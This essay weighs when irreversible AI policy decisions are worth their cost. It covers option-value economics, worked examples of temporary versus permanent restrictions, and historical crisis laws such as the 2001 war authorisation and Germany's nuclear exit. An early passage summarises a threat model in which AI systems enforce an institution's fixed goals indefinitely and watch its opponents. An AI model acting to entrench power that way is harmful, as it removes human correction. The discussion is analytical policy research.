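*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI could lock in a false belief. In its model, a group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI her estimate. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. Each person treats the report as new evidence even though it already includes her own estimate, so she counts her evidence twice, and the error feeds into the next round.

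Whether this does lasting damage depends on the number of people, how much the AI trusts each person, and how much each person trusts the AI. If the product of the three is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the group settles on a false answer and grows ever more confident in it. With 100 people, raising both trust weights from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the product from 0.81 to 1.21, which is enough to keep the group from reaching the truth.

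The result assumes that people never talk to each other and never notice the double counting. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking, or an AI that learns from sources other than people, could correct the group's beliefs. In real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, they found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a drop in variety doesn't show that people hold false beliefs.

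The most ambitious claim, made in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), is that AI could make it feasible to run an institution with fixed goals for millions of years. Past regimes changed because leaders died, officials drifted from the founders' aims, and rebels or foreign powers overthrew them. An AI system could store the founders' aims exactly, with copies in many places. Other AI systems could enforce those aims, and when in doubt, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system and ask it what to do.

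The argument has three main assumptions. The first is that AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. The second is that somebody has learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, which Finnveden and colleagues concede nobody can do yet. The third is that the institution already dominates the world's economy and armies. They claim only that such lock-in is feasible under these assumptions, and leave open whether anyone would want it.

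Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) goes further and argues that events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects of this sort. It assumes that AI of this kind will probably arrive and bring explosive technological change. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty, so the point of no return might come long before permanent control was possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a country might use AI to make a threat of retaliation that it could not withdraw.

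Jedlička's main complaint about scenarios of gradual AI takeover is that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, when in reality people resist. That complaint applies here too, although he admits that the direct impact of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, was often short-lived. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that a dominant institution could watch its opponents and outnumber them with loyal machines, but this assumes that an institution has become dominant. If no country or company gets that far ahead, rivals and rebels will probably keep overturning decisions, as they always have.

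Forethought suggests that, even without a dominant power, two countries could bind themselves indefinitely by building their military and police AI to obey a treaty. Each would have to verify what the other had built, which no one can do today. Such a treaty would have no three-month exit and would belong near the top of the table, beside open weights.

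## When waiting is worth its cost

An irreversible decision removes the chance to decide later, when people may know more. Economists call the value of keeping that chance option value. It is a reason to wait that doesn't depend on fear. But waiting gains nothing if nobody learns anything, and it can make things much worse if harm builds up in the meantime.

### The price of closing off a choice

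The French economist Claude Henry worked out the idea in 1974, as did Arrow and Fisher, independently, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that its owner can clear for farmland now, clear later or keep. She knows what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. A conventional analysis favours clearing the forest if the crops are worth more than the forest's average value. But she could also keep the forest for now, find out what is in it, and then choose. She can still clear it later if it turns out to be ordinary, but she can't bring back a valuable forest once she has cleared it. Clearing it today therefore has to be worth more than waiting, which is a stricter test than being worth more than the forest's average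 value.

To put this in symbols for AI, suppose a government could permanently restrict some use of it. Let R be what the restriction would be worth from next year on, compared with having none. R is positive if the danger proves serious and negative if it proves mild. Then:

Option value = E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

E is the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes, and max is the larger of two numbers. A government that learns R before it chooses will restrict only when R is positive, so the choice is worth E[max(R, 0)] to it. A government that has to choose without learning R gets max(E[R], 0). The first value is never smaller than the second, because a government can always ignore what it learns. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the general version.

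Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait for news about prices, and they argued that it should count this loss as part of what the factory costs. If A is the value of acting at once and W the value of waiting and then deciding with better information, their measure is:

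Option value = max(A, W) − max(A, 0)

Fisher later tried to prove that the two measures are equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) replied in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that Dixit and Pindyck's measure also includes what postponement would gain or lose if nobody learned anything. Both measures lead to the same rule, which is to act irreversibly now only if A is greater than W, not whenever A is positive.

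The formulas work even for a decision-maker who cares only about averages, so using them doesn't require timidity. In 1979 the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a different approach, a "heuristics of fear," which Li describes as giving disproportionate weight to catastrophe when the consequences are irreversible. A person can reject Jonas's approach and still accept option value.

Few studies have measured how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement. Because these results differ so much, it seems best to calculate option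 value separately for each decision.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature is considering a restriction on some kind of AI system. There is a 40% chance that the danger is serious and a 60% chance that it is mild, and in a year everyone will know which. Compared with never acting, a permanent restriction is worth +100 if the danger is serious and −80 if it is mild. A tenth of each value comes from the first year.

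| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict permanently now | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 | −8 |
| Restrict for one year, then decide | 0.1 × (−8) + 0.4 × 90 | 35.2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0.4 × 90 | 36 |
| Wait a year while a further 30 of harm becomes irreversible | 0.4 × (90 − 30) | 24 |

Both the one-year rule and the year of waiting let the legislature learn whether the danger is serious before it decides whether to restrict permanently. It can then gain the remaining 90 by restricting if the danger is serious, and avoid losing the remaining 72 if the danger is mild. The option value is 36 compared with leaving things alone, which would be the better choice for a legislature that learned nothing, because it would expect a loss from restricting.

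Waiting is better than the temporary one-year rule by only 0.8, and small changes in the assumptions can erase that lead. If the danger is serious and waiting makes just 2 units of harm irreversible, the two options are equal. With 30 units, the value of waiting falls to 24, well below that of the one-year rule. Even with no irreversible harm, the one-year rule is better if the probability of serious danger is above about 0.44, rather than the 0.4 assumed here.

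The weakness of the temporary rule is that it may not end. Suppose that when the danger turns out to be mild, the rule wrongly persists with probability s. The expected loss is 0.6 × 72 × s, so the rule is worth 35.2 − 43.2s. This drops below 24, the value of waiting when the harm is irreversible, once s passes about 0.26. If s is 1, the rule is worth −8, the same as the permanent restriction. The case for temporary rules therefore depends heavily on how often they end, and there is some historical evidence on this.

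A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can make a similar calculation, with a year of hosted access in place of the temporary rule.

The example assumes that the legislature will learn the truth by the end of the year. If nobody learned anything in that time, the legislature would face the same gamble as before, and waiting would have been worth nothing. The example also assumes that the legislature will learn the truth whatever it decides. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had similarly assumed that information about the land comes with time, whether or not anyone develops it. Economists who study AI disagree about this assumption.

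### Slow adoption when time brings the answers

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society grows more confident.

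A sector should switch once today's gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how soon it would arrive, how likely the sector is to get stuck, and how harmful being stuck would be. Sectors with little potential for harm therefore switch first. Adoption starts slowly and typically speeds up later.

For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a new technology will lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot return to the old one. By their formula, the probability that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the whole economy should have adopted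 the new one after about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, this should take almost 60.

Faster growth in a technology's capabilities can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also raises the potential damage faster. The other is that when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them. This argument holds only when the potential damage is larger than the benefits. In sectors where the potential damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

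Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and admit huge uncertainty about the right numbers, so the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. They got the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. Some of their assumptions also understate the harm of delay. In their model, the technology improves at the same rate however few people use it, although in reality customers' money pays for much of the improvement. The model also has no rival country that could take advantage of the delay.

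A more robust result is that companies will adopt AI too fast if they don't bear all the harm it causes. They may also adopt its uses in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at a single rate would slow adoption but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest prohibiting the most dangerous uses until a set date while allowing the others, which targets the harm better than a general pause. The regulator would need to know roughly which uses are the most dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous they are.

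### Faster adoption when people learn from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that regulators may learn very little just by waiting. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can understand AI without using it "lab learning". His own model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely the regulator is to discover any harm before the second.

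Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but has a 0.4 probability of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. The first period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2. But people learn from wide use whether AI is harmful. They stop if it is, and otherwise, with a probability of 0.6, they carry on and gain another 1. Counting both periods equally, the expected total is 0.4, so it makes sense to accept an expected loss in the first period in order to find out.

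That calculation depends on people being able to stop. Gans compares the cases with what a regulator would do if it could not expect to learn more. He calls a regulator "optimistic" if it would approve AI on present evidence and "pessimistic" if it would not.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
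| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Surprisingly, a pessimist can speed up adoption even when it is irreversible. She would otherwise approve nothing, and a small amount of use might show her that AI is safe enough to approve. If she is pessimistic enough, she does not speed it up.

Gans is persuasive about harms that depend on how people respond. A laboratory that can test whether a chatbot writes a good essay can't easily test what happens to a school after pupils lose the motivation to write their own, or find a personal tutor that suits them better. His argument is weaker for harms that could be permanent the first time they occur. He concentrates on job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and regards fears of catastrophe as mostly about future systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit either view well. OpenAI's testing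 revealed a dangerous ability before any public release, as proponents of lab learning would expect, but the test reached a real company's systems.

If Gans is right about a particular harm, a one-year restriction stops the use that would have revealed the truth and leaves the legislature as ignorant as before. In the worked example, the restriction's value then falls from 35.2 to −0.8. Anyone proposing a pause should therefore explain where the evidence will come from while it lasts. In his Project Syndicate column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans favoured small-scale experiments over a pause because they might reveal harm while it is still possible to limit the damage.

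### Piloting early and committing late

A company choosing whether to rebuild its work around AI faces a smaller version of the problem. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) considers three choices: deploy now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying costs a large sum that the company cannot recover, and the installed system gets only part of the benefit of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less and earns nothing directly, but staff learn things that make a later deployment more valuable. Waiting costs nothing, but staff learn nothing from it.

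In one of Tewari's examples, a system that captures a fifth of later improvement is worth −0.098 if the company deploys it now, while waiting is worth 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the system could capture four-fifths of later improvement, deploying now would be worth 0.358 and would be by far the best option. The company's choice depends on how easily it can swap in a better model later. Greater uncertainty about how good AI will become raises the value of piloting and waiting, because the company can still decide not to deploy, but it doesn't change the value of deploying now, which depends only on how good AI becomes on average.

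These units have no real-world meaning. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose the numbers to show how the three choices differ. His model leaves out harm to anyone outside the company and any real competition between adopters, though he notes that the prospect of losing customers would favour deploying sooner. The most useful lesson is that a pilot is justified only if the company learns something from it that will still be true after the AI model changes. Knowledge of which cases need human judgement will probably outlast this year's AI model, unlike knowledge of its quirks. Tewari also wants companies to say in advance what result would turn a pilot into a deployment and what would end it, because a pilot without such a rule is a kind of stalling.

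### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Gans's column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *The right way to regulate AI*, cites the inventor Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Leaded petrol caused lead poisoning and Freon damaged the ozone layer before governments eventually banned both.

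Amodei presents Anthropic's political strategy as an answer to this dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take, and he thought detailed laws would probably miss the worst of them. His evidence came from Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules. When a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, he wrote, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of the effort. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own rules. Anthropic therefore backed measures meant to "preserve optionality", such as disclosure of safety tests, limits on chip exports and better data on jobs.

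He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify binding tests, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. But he would limit that power to four kinds of risk and leave harsher measures until the evidence calls for them. This approach uses option value consistently. It also had a drawback, since he worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology.

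The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the chance to shape AI is shrinking quickly, but also that the European Union's AI Act may have come too early and committed institutions to the wrong path. The Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. Over the same period, according to estimates the Centre cites, the effective computing power behind AI was growing by a factor of 12 to 15 each year, or more than a thousandfold over three years.

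Collingridge recommended designing decisions and technologies so that people can correct them later. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Gans similarly proposes public funding for alternative AI designs, so that a regulator who discovers a harm has something to switch to. He gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs steered the early choice of reactors away from designs that might have been safer and more efficient.

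### Not deciding is also a decision

Waiting until we know more favors those who benefit from the present course, even though it sounds neutral. While a legislature waits, developers keep publishing model weights, employers keep replacing staff, and the companies that profit gain a reason to defend both. By the time the evidence is in, the legislature may have lost the choice it waited to make, leaving the matter settled without a vote.

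Pausing AI isn't neutral either, because people lose the benefits they would have had during the pause. Amodei gives this as a reason to treat AI's products differently from AI itself. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. He fears that AI will produce more promising drugs than the system can handle, and with medicines he worries more that regulators will delay benefits than that they will miss risks.

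The objection is strong, and it defeats the simple version of both positions, because nobody can keep every option open. The OECD makes the same point about climate change. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but damage to the climate may be impossible to reverse, so waiting protects the money and puts the climate at risk. In AI, delaying restrictions protects the benefits, while delaying releases protects against the harms.

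But the objection supports acting quickly more than it supports acting permanently. In the worked example, irreversible harm made waiting worse than the one-year rule, though still better than the permanent restriction. Even if a year's wait destroyed all the good that a later restriction could do, waiting would be worth 0, compared with −8 for the permanent restriction. Showing that a decision is urgent therefore doesn't show that it should be permanent. That requires a further argument, such as a reason to think that the chance to make the decision will not come again.

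### How far behind is China?

For many people, the decisive argument against delay is that a rival will use the time to catch up. The rival they have in mind is usually China, so the argument depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. American companies can slow down and stay ahead if their lead is years long, but even a short pause might use up a lead of a few months.

Amodei claims that the United States is ahead overall and credits much of that lead to export controls on chips. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, lists China's advances among the reasons the race continued after a 2023 call for a pause. Neither offers a measurement. The Chinese open model that helped Hugging Face respond to the July break-in doesn't show which country is ahead either, because guardrails, not a lack of ability, kept the first commercial model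 Hugging Face tried from helping.

People can also disagree about the lag because they are measuring different things. A country might be close behind on public tests, much further behind in the chips it needs to train and run models, and at an unknown distance from what American companies have built but not released. An estimate of one of these gaps can't be used as an estimate of the others.

The effect of a delay also depends on how Chinese developers make progress. If they learn mostly by copying American models, then slowing American developers also slows them, and the gap may hardly change. If they advance independently, a three-month delay to each of four successive models could shrink the American lead by up to a year. Much of that loss would be avoided if both countries slowed down, provided that each could check on the other. Both the size of the gap and the extent to which Chinese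 developers depend on American models are uncertain, so this evidence does not support a confident claim that a pause would or would not hand victory to China.

### Slow down, stop or keep going

Amodei wants to slow down, and has since put the waits at 14 days for his own company and 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Ramos agrees that AI companies need breathing space but thinks it is worthwhile mainly if governments use the time to build public oversight. President Trump's executive order calls on frontier companies to let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before other partners get access. Ramos doubts that the government has enough experts to do this that quickly. Her argument fits the theory, because waiting has no option value if the government lacks the staff to learn anything in that time. Hiring those experts might also take longer than any pause currently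 proposed.

People who oppose a pause rarely claim that AI is harmless. Gans comes closest to offering a theory for their position. He accepts that a pause may sometimes be advisable, but he wants the fears behind it to rest on more than speculation, because a pause is certain to delay benefits. This is a good argument when the harm is reversible and becomes visible as people use AI. It gives less support to people who want no restrictions at all, because learning from use helps only if someone is watching for harm and can respond.

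In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) argues for stopping. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 isn't enough when the edge could be anywhere, and after reading Amodei's figures he thought the offer was closer to 85. He supports SURA, the position that companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* set off the recent debate, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin wrote replies defending SURA.

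Option value gives Häggström some support, because a company that stops can start again, though perhaps not from the same position, whereas human extinction is irreversible. But his car metaphor leaves out competitors. If one company stops and its rivals continue, the danger remains, and the company loses some of its influence over them. Amodei will not adopt the longer waits without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström answers that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. The practical value of this moral principle depends on whether a company's example would persuade others to follow.

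The worked example can also be used to show what would justify a separate proposal, a permanent legal ban. Suppose a temporary rule has a one in five chance of lapsing when the danger is serious and the rule is still needed, and no chance of persisting when it should end. With the original stakes, a permanent restriction is then better than a one-year rule only if the probability of serious danger is above 80 percent. If the danger is extinction, and the restriction is therefore worth a hundred times more in the serious case, the threshold falls to about 4 percent. But for someone who believes that humanity would also lose a hundred times more in benefits under a permanent ban, the threshold returns to 80 percent. Two people can therefore agree on how likely the danger is and still reach opposite conclusions about permanence, because they disagree about how bad the danger would be compared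 with the loss of benefits.

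## Whether rules made in a crisis outlast it

Few AI rules are old enough to show how long a hasty decision lasts, but economists and historians have followed some rules prompted by wars, accidents and recessions for decades. Their work shows that hurried decisions can be very hard to undo, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of three crises: the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each, the government taxed, spent and regulated more. According to a summary of his argument by Econlib, a site that favours free markets, the government gave up much of the added power afterwards, but never all of it. Higgs called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only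 one way.

Federal spending was about 10 percent of national output in 1940, over 40 percent in 1944 and about 11 percent in 1948, so most of the wartime increase was reversed. But Higgs cared more about authority than about spending. Once a government has rationed goods or fixed prices, doing so again is easier because officials know how and voters have lived with it. The Independent Institute, which promotes his book, says this erodes traditional barriers to government's growth. Writers sympathetic to Higgs have since extended the idea to overlapping crises. Hall (2025) describes a study of American nuclear weapons in which several emergencies, some real and some only perceived, each added to the government's growth.

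Statistical studies mostly measure spending because it is easy to count. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) used data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for 1975 to 1998. It found that government spending rose as a share of the economy in recessions and only partly fell back in expansions. The long-run effect was about 2 percent of GDP, which explains only part of the growth in government over the period. *Crises and government* (2018) found that government was larger five years after a currency crisis, and that the increase was bigger after ten. This fits Higgs's theory, though countries that suffer currency crises may differ from others in ways that make their governments grow.

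The main objection is that governments were growing anyway. Spending might jump during a crisis and then return to a trend that was already rising. To distinguish this from a ratchet, researchers have to project the old trend forward, and the result can depend on which years they start from. In a discussion at Econlib (2014), one reader thought only the Great Depression had permanently raised the rate of growth, while another complained that a chart of Sweden's spending could support either side.

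Crises can also lead governments to regulate less. People's Pundit Daily (2018), a blog whose author usually agrees with Higgs, reported on International Monetary Fund research into major labour and product market reforms in advanced countries. He thought it might show that economic crises push politicians to free up markets instead of restricting them. This suggests that the direction of the change depends on the crisis and on who is in power. The worry about permanent decisions still applies, because a hasty deregulation can outlast a crisis just as a hasty restriction can.

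The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied emergency powers more directly, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to deteriorate during a state of emergency. Part of this link may arise because leaders who already want to weaken the courts have a reason to declare an emergency. None of these studies tracks whether individual rules survive, so the rest of the evidence comes from cases.

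### The 2001 authorisation of force

Congress authorised the use of military force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, and the president signed it four days later. The authorisation passed the House by 420 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0, and was 60 words long, according to Americans for Propriety's *AUMF repeal* (2025). It let the president use force against anyone he determined had planned or aided the attacks, or had harboured those who did.

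In those three days, Congress refused the White House's first request, which was for the power to pre-empt any future act of terrorism or aggression. But it set no end date on the authorisation it passed. The invasion of Afghanistan began in October, so Congress did have a deadline to authorise something, but the authorisation didn't have to be permanent. Barbara Lee, the only member to vote against it, received death threats, which is a bad sign if one test for panic is whether informed people can safely object.

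Later presidents greatly expanded the use of the 2001 measure. A Brown University study cited in *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) found that they had used it to justify action in at least 22 countries by 2021. President Obama applied it to the Islamic State, which did not exist in 2001 (The Washington Times, 2025). The government also relied on it to hold prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The Supreme Court limited that power in three rulings between 2004 and 2008. It let an American citizen contest his detention, then rejected the president's military tribunals, and finally let foreign prisoners challenge their detention in court.

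American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, but the 2001 authorisation was still in force in September 2026, and the government had recently cited it for strikes in Nigeria. According to the Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025), it is the only such authorisation in American history with no named enemy, geographic limit, duration or list of permitted operations. A bipartisan group introduced a bill to repeal it in December 2025, but the bill has not advanced in the House. Congress did repeal two other authorisations that month, from 1991 and 2002, for wars against Iraq. The House had first voted to repeal the 2002 measure in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025).

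The effect of the decision is very hard to isolate. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that the wars after September 2001 had cost about 8 trillion dollars, including future care for veterans, and had killed about 900,000 people. Those totals include the Iraq war, which had its own authorisation. Presidents also claim power to use force under the Constitution, and the president did not cite the 2001 measure for the recent action in Iran. A narrower law might therefore have prevented much less fighting than the 2001 measure's long use suggests. But Congress clearly lost the requirement that a president return to it for new approval.

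### Germany's nuclear exit

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Within four days, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut for three months. Parliament voted at the end of June to close eight of the country's 17 reactors permanently and the rest by the end of 2022, and the law took effect in August.

Germany had first legislated for a nuclear exit in 2002, and Merkel's government moved to reverse that law only in 2010, according to the industry body Foro Nuclear. After Fukushima, the government abandoned its months-old reversal and returned to roughly the earlier course. A state election was also due on 27 March, so electoral calculation may explain the speed of the decision as well as fear does.

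Germany's three-month reactor shutdown after Fukushima looked a lot like a way to slow the decision, since it had an end date and gave two commissions time to study the matter. The reactor safety commission reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and the government followed that advice. This casts doubt on the premise that a slower procedure produces better decisions, because people can use a pause to gather evidence and then do what they already wanted to do.

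The best estimate of the cost comes from Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha's *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022). They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each power plant would produce in each hour, given demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the grid. They then compared the actual phase-out with a scenario in which the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. They estimated the social cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

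Jarvis and his co-authors think a government would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to conclude that the exit was worthwhile. But their comparison does not separate the cost of panic from the cost of a policy Germany had chosen years earlier. If the 2002 law had stayed in force, some of the same reactors would have closed during the 2010s anyway. The government also agreed in 2021 to pay the power companies about 2.4 billion euros in compensation for the 2011 reversal.

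In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschênes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. He offers some possible reasons, including a protest movement dating back to the 1970s. People also remember Chernobyl, whereas deaths from coal are hard to trace to a particular plant. Support that lasts four years is more than a momentary panic, though people can also misjudge a risk calmly.

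Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Germany a good reason to reconsider closing its nuclear plants. Gas prices rose, and Germany brought coal plants back into service. According to Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026), a memo inside the economics ministry recommended looking at a limited extension for the remaining reactors, but it stayed in the office of senior official Patrick Graichen and never reached the minister. The ministry said there was too little fuel, while the supplier, Westinghouse, said nobody had asked whether it could deliver sooner. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, less than four months after the original deadline. Graichen has since conceded that keeping them would have given Germany more electricity at fairly low cost.

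Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's nuclear exit a strategic mistake in March 2026 but also "irreversible", according to Environment Africa Magazine's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026). Some former plant managers disagree. Their letter to the government, described in World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), cites a pro-nuclear report claiming that up to 14 reactors could run again. The managers are obviously attached to the industry, and they admit that the plants' owners have no interest in a restart under present rules. According to the report, dismantling should stop soon because it adds to the damage, though a restart will remain possible for several years. The law would be fairly simple to change, but doing so becomes less useful with each year of dismantling.

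### Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act

In May 1991 a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, one of several widely reported attacks on children. The Dangerous Dogs Act became law that July. It banned four types of dog traditionally bred for fighting, including the pit bull terrier, unless the owner had a certificate of exemption. The RSPCA, an animal charity that campaigns against the ban, says in *Breed Specific Legislation* that the Act was one of the first laws in the world to target particular breeds.

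Critics have plenty of evidence that the law did not solve the problem. A review after five years found no significant fall in bites, according to the British Veterinary Association's *BVA and BSAVA position on the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2023). The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's report *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018) found that hospital admissions for dog attacks had risen by 81 percent since 2005. The committee saw too little evidence for the government's claim that the ban was essential to public safety.

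These figures don't show that the ban did nothing. *How many people have been bitten by dogs?* explains that the hospital data mix bites with other injuries, such as those from a dog knocking someone over. Admissions also depend on how many dogs there are and how readily hospitals admit people. The BBC's *The Dangerous Dogs Act 25 years on* gave the RSPCA's count of 30 deaths since 1991, 21 of them involving types the law did not ban. The other nine apparently involved banned types, which is a lot if the law had made those dogs rare, although opponents of the law cite figures like these to show that it targets the wrong dogs. Rebecca Brown also argues on an Oxford ethics blog that nobody needs a trial to conclude that a pit bull can do more damage than a toy poodle.

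The ban's harm is easier to see than its benefits. Battersea, a dogs' home, put down 91 healthy pit bull types in one year because of the law, and believed it could have found homes for at least 71 percent of them.

Parliament softened the act in 1997 by letting courts spare some banned dogs. The ban survived the committee's criticism in 2018, and the government added a fifth type, the XL Bully, after a sharp rise in deaths in 2023. Recorded offences rose by 4 percent in 2024, and Countryfile's *Two years on* described the new ban's effect as unclear. Breed bans do not always last. More than seventy municipalities in Missouri passed them, and at least a dozen have repealed them since 2018, according to *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* (Wyker and Gupta, 2024).

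### A drug law that lasted, and emergency rules that did not

Some rules from a crisis have lasted because people came to value them. The standard example is the American drug law of 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. After newspapers reported her story in July 1962, Congress revived a drug bill by Senator Estes Kefauver that had been stuck for over a year. Congress removed his main measures on prices, and President Kennedy signed the bill in October.

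Before 1962, companies had to show that a new drug was safe. A law passed that year also required them to show, through well-controlled studies, that the drug worked. The FDA then reviewed some 3,400 older products and found about a thousand of them ineffective.

The 1962 law was only loosely related to the disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the old law had already kept it off the American market. The new law's most relevant part was tighter rules on experimental drugs, since the manufacturer had given samples to American doctors and some pregnant women had taken them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries. Amodei's complaint about slow drug approval is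 part of the same dispute. But few people now want drugs to be sold without evidence that they work, and Congress and the FDA have since added faster approval routes for drugs that treat rare or deadly diseases.

Other crisis measures ended. The US government dropped most of its rationing and price controls within two years of the Second World War. Governments almost everywhere have lifted their Covid-19 lockdowns. Sometimes only part of a measure survives. President Nixon froze American wages and prices for 90 days in August 1971. Most of the controls that followed lapsed in 1974, but those on oil lasted until 1981.

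Japan, where the accident happened, is the most useful comparison with Germany. It had shut all its reactors by May 2012, but it kept many of them intact and has restarted more than a dozen since 2015. Japan had at least as much reason for fear as Germany, and its first response was more drastic but easier to reverse.

### What separates the rules that worked

Preparation is the most popular explanation. It makes a rule more workable and reduces careless drafting, but it can't settle whether the policy is a good idea. Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, so in 1962 Congress had a detailed proposal that people had already argued over. Chatham House, a British think tank, credits the nuclear safety agreements after Chernobyl partly to an international agency that already existed. The authorisation of force had no such preparation, and breed bans were almost untried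 in 1991. But the German exit was among the best prepared of all, since it followed nine years of law and decades of argument.

It matters whether a rule can be revised, and also whether it is easier to widen than to narrow. A president can widen the 2001 authorisation by reinterpreting it, while narrowing it takes an act of Congress, which the president can veto. British ministers can ban another type of dog by order, but the act itself names the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, so only Parliament can remove them. Rules like these will tend to grow even if nobody intends it. An AI law would have the same problem if it let a regulator add models to a restricted list but required a new statute to remove one.

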